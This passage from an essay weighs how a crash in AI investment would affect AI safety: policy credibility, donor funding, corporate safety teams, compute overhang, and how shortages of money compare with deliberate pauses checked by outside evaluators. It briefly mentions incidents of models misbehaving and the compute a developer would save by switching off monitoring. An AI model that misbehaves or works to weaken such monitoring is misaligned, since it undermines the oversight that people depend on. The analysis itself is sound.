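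One reader complained that Remmelt never explained how to use a crash. Remmelt had given a partial answer the year before, under a post titled *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024). He proposed requiring developers to design each model for stated uses and to have independent auditors check its safety tests before they sell it. A government could enforce these requirements even if people disagreed about how dangerous future AI will be.

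He also kept changing his forecast of whether there would be a crash, meaning a large fall in both AI investment and AI shares by August 2029 that lasted at least three months.

| Date of forecast | Chance of a crash | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80% or more | – |
| October 2024 | 90% or more | None given |
| November 2024 | 80% | – |
| 12 February 2025 | 40% | Technology leaders had gained influence over the US government faster than he expected |
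| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft had cancelled data-centre deals, and developers were still losing money |
| 8 March 2025 | 60% | He thought he had overreacted in February |
| 17 March 2025 | 70% | He had weighed the evidence more thoroughly |

The doubt he raised in February weakens the plan more than it weakens the forecast. If AI companies have close allies in government, they may keep their influence even when their shares fall. He also noted that a large cut from a much higher level of investment would look different from one in 2024. Later figures support this: if the four biggest hyperscalers halved their 2026 capital expenditure of nearly $750 billion, they would still be spending about 50% more than in 2024.

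Another reader, Karthik Tadepalli, thought that the US government might prop up AI companies to keep ahead of China. Remmelt disagreed, but said that support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip making, might change his mind. In July 2026, OpenAI expected to use up almost exactly that much cash by 2030. A rescue that large would also give the government enough power over the company to demand safety measures or faster progress.

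It isn't obvious that poorer companies would mean stricter laws, either. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked this autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But Amodei pointed out in reply to a critic that Anthropic had also helped pass SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and had argued for a stronger version. A crash would have reduced Anthropic's influence over both bills.

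Governments have also obtained some promises without a crash. Six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, a week before the Nasdaq reached its record. The accord is voluntary, so people waiting for a crash could fairly answer that rich companies will give only voluntary promises.

### Who loses credibility

Leicht expects a crash to harm AI policy more than AI progress. Most experts on frontier AI earned their reputation by correctly predicting faster progress than others expected. Policymakers keep old memos to compare, and if AI shares collapse, they may conclude that these experts were wrong, even if the models are still improving. He thinks AI developers arguably have the most credibility to lose, since they made the most optimistic public predictions. But policies against catastrophic risks would suffer too, because they often make sense only to people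 who expect very capable AI.

Those policies also have little natural support in American politics. In Leicht's account, the right dislikes regulation, while the left distrusts Silicon Valley's claims about what AI will become. He fears that after a crash, politicians would turn to populist measures against AI companies instead.

This is close to what the campaigners want. Both sides expect that warnings about very powerful AI would be ridiculed after a crash, but they disagree about whether laws passed out of anger would help. That depends largely on the law. Requiring developers to pay artists for training data would raise developers' costs, but it wouldn't stop a developer from running a dangerous model internally. A cap on training compute could prevent that if the government were able to enforce it.

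Leicht recommends that people who made bold predictions keep quiet for a while after a crash, since every reminder of those predictions would hurt them. He also thinks a small crash could be useful. Policymakers tend to judge AI by the products on sale, but some of the worst risks come from models that developers use internally. A crash might stop policymakers from treating a disappointing product as proof that the risk has gone.

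His worry was more justified in 2025, when many people thought GPT-5 was a disappointment and warnings about AI relied heavily on forecasts. By September 2026, as Cotra describes, a series of incidents in which models misbehaved had led researchers and company leaders to call for slower development. A fall in share prices wouldn't change the evidence from those incidents.

The effect of a crash on risk also depends on its cause. If investors leave because models have stopped improving, safety advocates lose credibility, but there is less immediate danger. A crash would be worse if companies failed to make profits while their models kept improving, because people would stop listening to advocates, who would gain little time.

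### Donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI

In *AI stocks could crash. And this could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) pointed out that many donors to AI safety own AI shares. Good Ventures, which provides much of the field's funding, still seemed to hold some of its old investment in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. He thought donors' capital might halve in a crash, because other risky investments would probably fall along with AI shares.

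An invented example shows how this could reach a research group. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, of which $600 million is in AI shares. AI shares fall by 50% and everything else it owns by 20%:

600 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.8 = 620

If the foundation gives away a fixed share of its wealth every year, its grants fall by 38%. If it had moved half its AI shares into safe bonds beforehand, it would have $770 million left and its grants would fall by 23%.

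Some donors hold AI shares because they expect the shares to rise if AI advances quickly, giving them more to spend when safety work is most urgent. If AI advances slowly, they lose money but have longer to solve the problem, which Todd counts as a partial consolation. One of his readers argued the opposite, that anyone who thinks AI is very hard to make safe should hold assets that gain when AI shares fall, because a slow period would be the best chance to work on the problem and that work would need money.

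Todd expected the squeeze to be milder than the one in 2023, after the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, predicts that a crash would not reduce funding at all, though it might indirectly damage reputations. Anthropic's stock market listing could help, because donors can now sell their shares more easily. But anyone who keeps their shares is still exposed to a crash, as is the public benefit fund to which, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recently made a 5% contribution of stock.

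### Safety teams at companies that need to save

The companies that build frontier models do much of the work on making them safe. OpenAI reorganised this work in the summer of 2026, while preparing to list its shares. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, OpenAI was reported to have closed its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks.

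OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened to OpenAI's preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and described the change as streamlining before its listing. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams take charge of particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, covers the same story, so it isn't a second case.

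In October OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust." The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The dismissals are worrying, but for reasons unrelated to money.

None of these cases shows a frontier developer cutting safety work to save money. The reorganisation before the listing comes closest, since investors may have wanted a simpler company. But OpenAI had also closed an earlier safety team, superalignment, in 2024, when investors were eager to fund the company. Developers evidently can neglect safety even when they have plenty of money, which makes it harder to say how much more they would neglect it if money were short.

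A developer on a frozen budget could still gain from cutting safety work, though. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes a fifth as much compute as the activity it watches. If so, a developer that switched it off could do 20% more with the same chips. If its compute normally triples every year, that equals about two months of growth without any extra spending. Releasing a model a month early, with less testing, would likewise bring in an extra month of revenue when the model faces the least competition.

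The White House accord may limit such cuts. It gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to form internal teams that monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

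A company could keep this promise with a very small team and a cheap auditor. But dismissing an auditor a year after hiring one at the President's request would be embarrassing, and a chief executive could use the accord to defend the safety budget against shareholders. The accord will first be seriously tested when a company that has signed it is running out of cash.

### When the money comes back

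A funding slump usually ends, and progress may then speed up. If hardware or methods improve while developers hold back large training runs, room for a fast jump in capability builds up, which is called *compute overhang*. When developers resume large runs, they can use all the improvements at once.

To estimate how much lost time a developer could recover, take the earlier example in which compute and the algorithmic gain both tripled every year. Investors freeze the developer's budget for two years. Cheaper chips let its compute grow 1.3-fold a year, and if half of algorithmic progress depends on compute, the algorithmic gain grows about 2-fold a year. The last column converts each shortfall into months of normal progress, at 9-fold growth in effective compute a year:

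months lost = 12 × log(shortfall) ÷ log 9

| | Growth over two normal years | Growth over two frozen years | Shortfall | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 5.3-fold | 9 |
| Algorithmic gain | 9-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.3-fold | 5 |
| Effective compute | 81-fold | 6.6-fold | 12.3-fold | 14 |

The two-year freeze therefore delays progress by about 14 months. If funding then grows at its old rate, the developer never makes up the lost time. If investors instead pay for all the missing chips, it recovers nine of the 14 months. The other five come from slower improvement in its methods. It might recover those too if the methods only seemed to improve more slowly because they work best at large scale. If they improved more slowly because the developer couldn't afford the experiments, it still has to run those experiments.

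Buying the missing chips also takes time. If, after the freeze, the developer's compute grew fivefold each year instead of threefold, it would need more than three years to close a 5.3-fold gap. It could catch up much faster if the chips already existed and cloud companies had been using them for something else. So a slump that leaves finished data centres half idle creates a larger overhang than one in which nobody builds them.

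A slowdown caused by lack of money can be temporary or lasting. Meta's spending quickly passed its old level once investors regained confidence in the company, but American shale producers never made up the growth they had missed. AI investors seem more likely to behave like Meta's, since a developer with a clearly better model has a good case for more money, but that is a guess about investors' attitudes several years from now.

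Catching up after a slump could also be more dangerous than steady growth. Anthropic's risk assessment lists as one of its limitations that a model's relevant capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. A developer whose compute jumps fivefold might train one very large model instead of two or three of increasing size. Researchers would then have no intermediate model in which to notice the first signs of trouble, and although the slump would have given them more time to study weak models, they would have less time to study strong ones.

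### A two-year delay with less safety research

Whether the extra time outweighs a cut in safety research depends partly on the length of the delay and the size of the cut. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a slump developers would build a dangerous AI system in four years, and that safety researchers produce 100 units of useful work a year. The researchers would have produced 400 units by the time developers built the system.

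Now investors lose patience. For four years, capability grows at half its normal speed, which puts the dangerous system two years behind schedule. Donors and companies also cut safety research by 40% for those four years, and restore it afterwards. If developers never catch up, the system arrives in year six, and researchers have had four lean years and two normal ones:

4 × 60 + 2 × 100 = 440

They end up 40 units ahead. But if developers recover half the delay once funding returns, the system arrives in year five:

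4 × 60 + 1 × 100 = 340

The world then reaches the dangerous system a year later than it would have without a slump, but is less prepared for it. The table shows how the total changes from 400 units under different assumptions.

| Delay left after catching up | Safety research not cut | Cut by 20% | Cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | +200 | +120 | +40 |
| 1.5 years | +150 | +70 | −10 |
| 1 year | +100 | +20 | −60 |

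Researchers come out ahead whenever

delay that remains > size of the cut × how long it lasts

Here the right-hand side is 40% of four years, or 1.6 years, so the slump does harm if developers recover more than about five months of the two-year delay. With a cut of 20%, they would have to recover more than 14 months for it to do harm.

The effect on safety research depends on how long the cut lasts. Stopping capability growth for two years would cause the same two-year delay as halving its speed for four. But a 40% cut to safety research would remove 0.8 years of work over two years and 1.6 years over four. If developers recovered half the delay, safety researchers would still gain time from the two-year stop but lose time from the four-year slowdown. Impatient investors are more likely to cause a long, mild slowdown than a complete stop.

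The example assumes that 40% less money means 40% less useful work. If donors dropped the least promising projects first, the loss would be smaller. If output rises with the square root of spending, for example, a 40% cut reduces output by about 23%, and researchers still have a small net gain even when developers recover half the delay. But if experienced researchers left for other jobs and never came back, output would stay low after funding recovered.

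The arithmetic applies less well to lawmaking, because a fall in AI shares doesn't make a parliament work 40% more slowly. A parliament could therefore use nearly all of the remaining delay. But it might lose interest, as Leicht fears, and then even a long delay would produce no law.

### A shortage of money compared with a deliberate pause

Many of the people who would welcome a slowdown would prefer one that developers or governments had planned.

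| | Shortage of money | Deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to slow down | Developers that can't raise enough | Developers that agree to, or everyone covered by a law |
| What triggers it | Disappointing returns or expensive borrowing | A dangerous model, an incident or an agreed threshold |
| What ends it | New funding | Meeting safety conditions, or losing the will to continue |
| What happens meanwhile | Cost cutting, with more effort on paying customers | Work on the safety problem, if developers keep their word |
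| Whether outsiders can check | Accounts show total spending, but rarely how a company uses its chips | Only with access to the company's systems |

A shortage of money slows the developers with the weakest finances, who may not be the ones with the most dangerous models. It has little effect on a profitable hyperscaler or a state-backed rival. A pause by a single company is similarly limited, because its competitors carry on. Only a law or a joint agreement could slow every leading developer at once, and a law in one country would still not cover developers in others.

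Lack of money and concern about safety are not entirely separate triggers for a slowdown, because a company's finances also affect whether it pauses voluntarily. Anthropic used to promise that it would slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. According to Mowshowitz, the latest version of its safety policy drops that promise, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that may decide for itself when to pause will weigh the cost, and one with little cash might be unable to afford a pause even if it has good reason to fear its next model.

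Deliberate pauses are much better for fixing problems than slowdowns caused by lack of money. OpenAI used its September pause to close the security gap that had caused it. A company that slows down because it is short of money doesn't have to fix anything, and it may lay off the staff who could.

Verifying a pause is hard because the most important evidence is inside the company. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which he called the key step toward making promises to slow down verifiable. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限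 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, and these terms are clearly better than those of the August review.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. These are good reasons to want a public regulator, but six well-informed people who are free to publish could still notice a large training run that the company had promised not to start. Investors have no comparable view of how a developer uses its chips, and a developer that is short of money hasn't promised anyone that it will train less.

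A shortage of money does, however, leave less overhang than a deliberate pause can. A developer that chooses to pause training for two years may keep buying chips. If its compute still triples every year, it ends the pause with nine times as much and can use all of it immediately. In the earlier example, a developer with a frozen budget has only 1.7 times as much and must spend years buying the rest. A deliberate pause would be as slow to reverse only if it came with limits on new chips or on how quickly training could grow afterwards.
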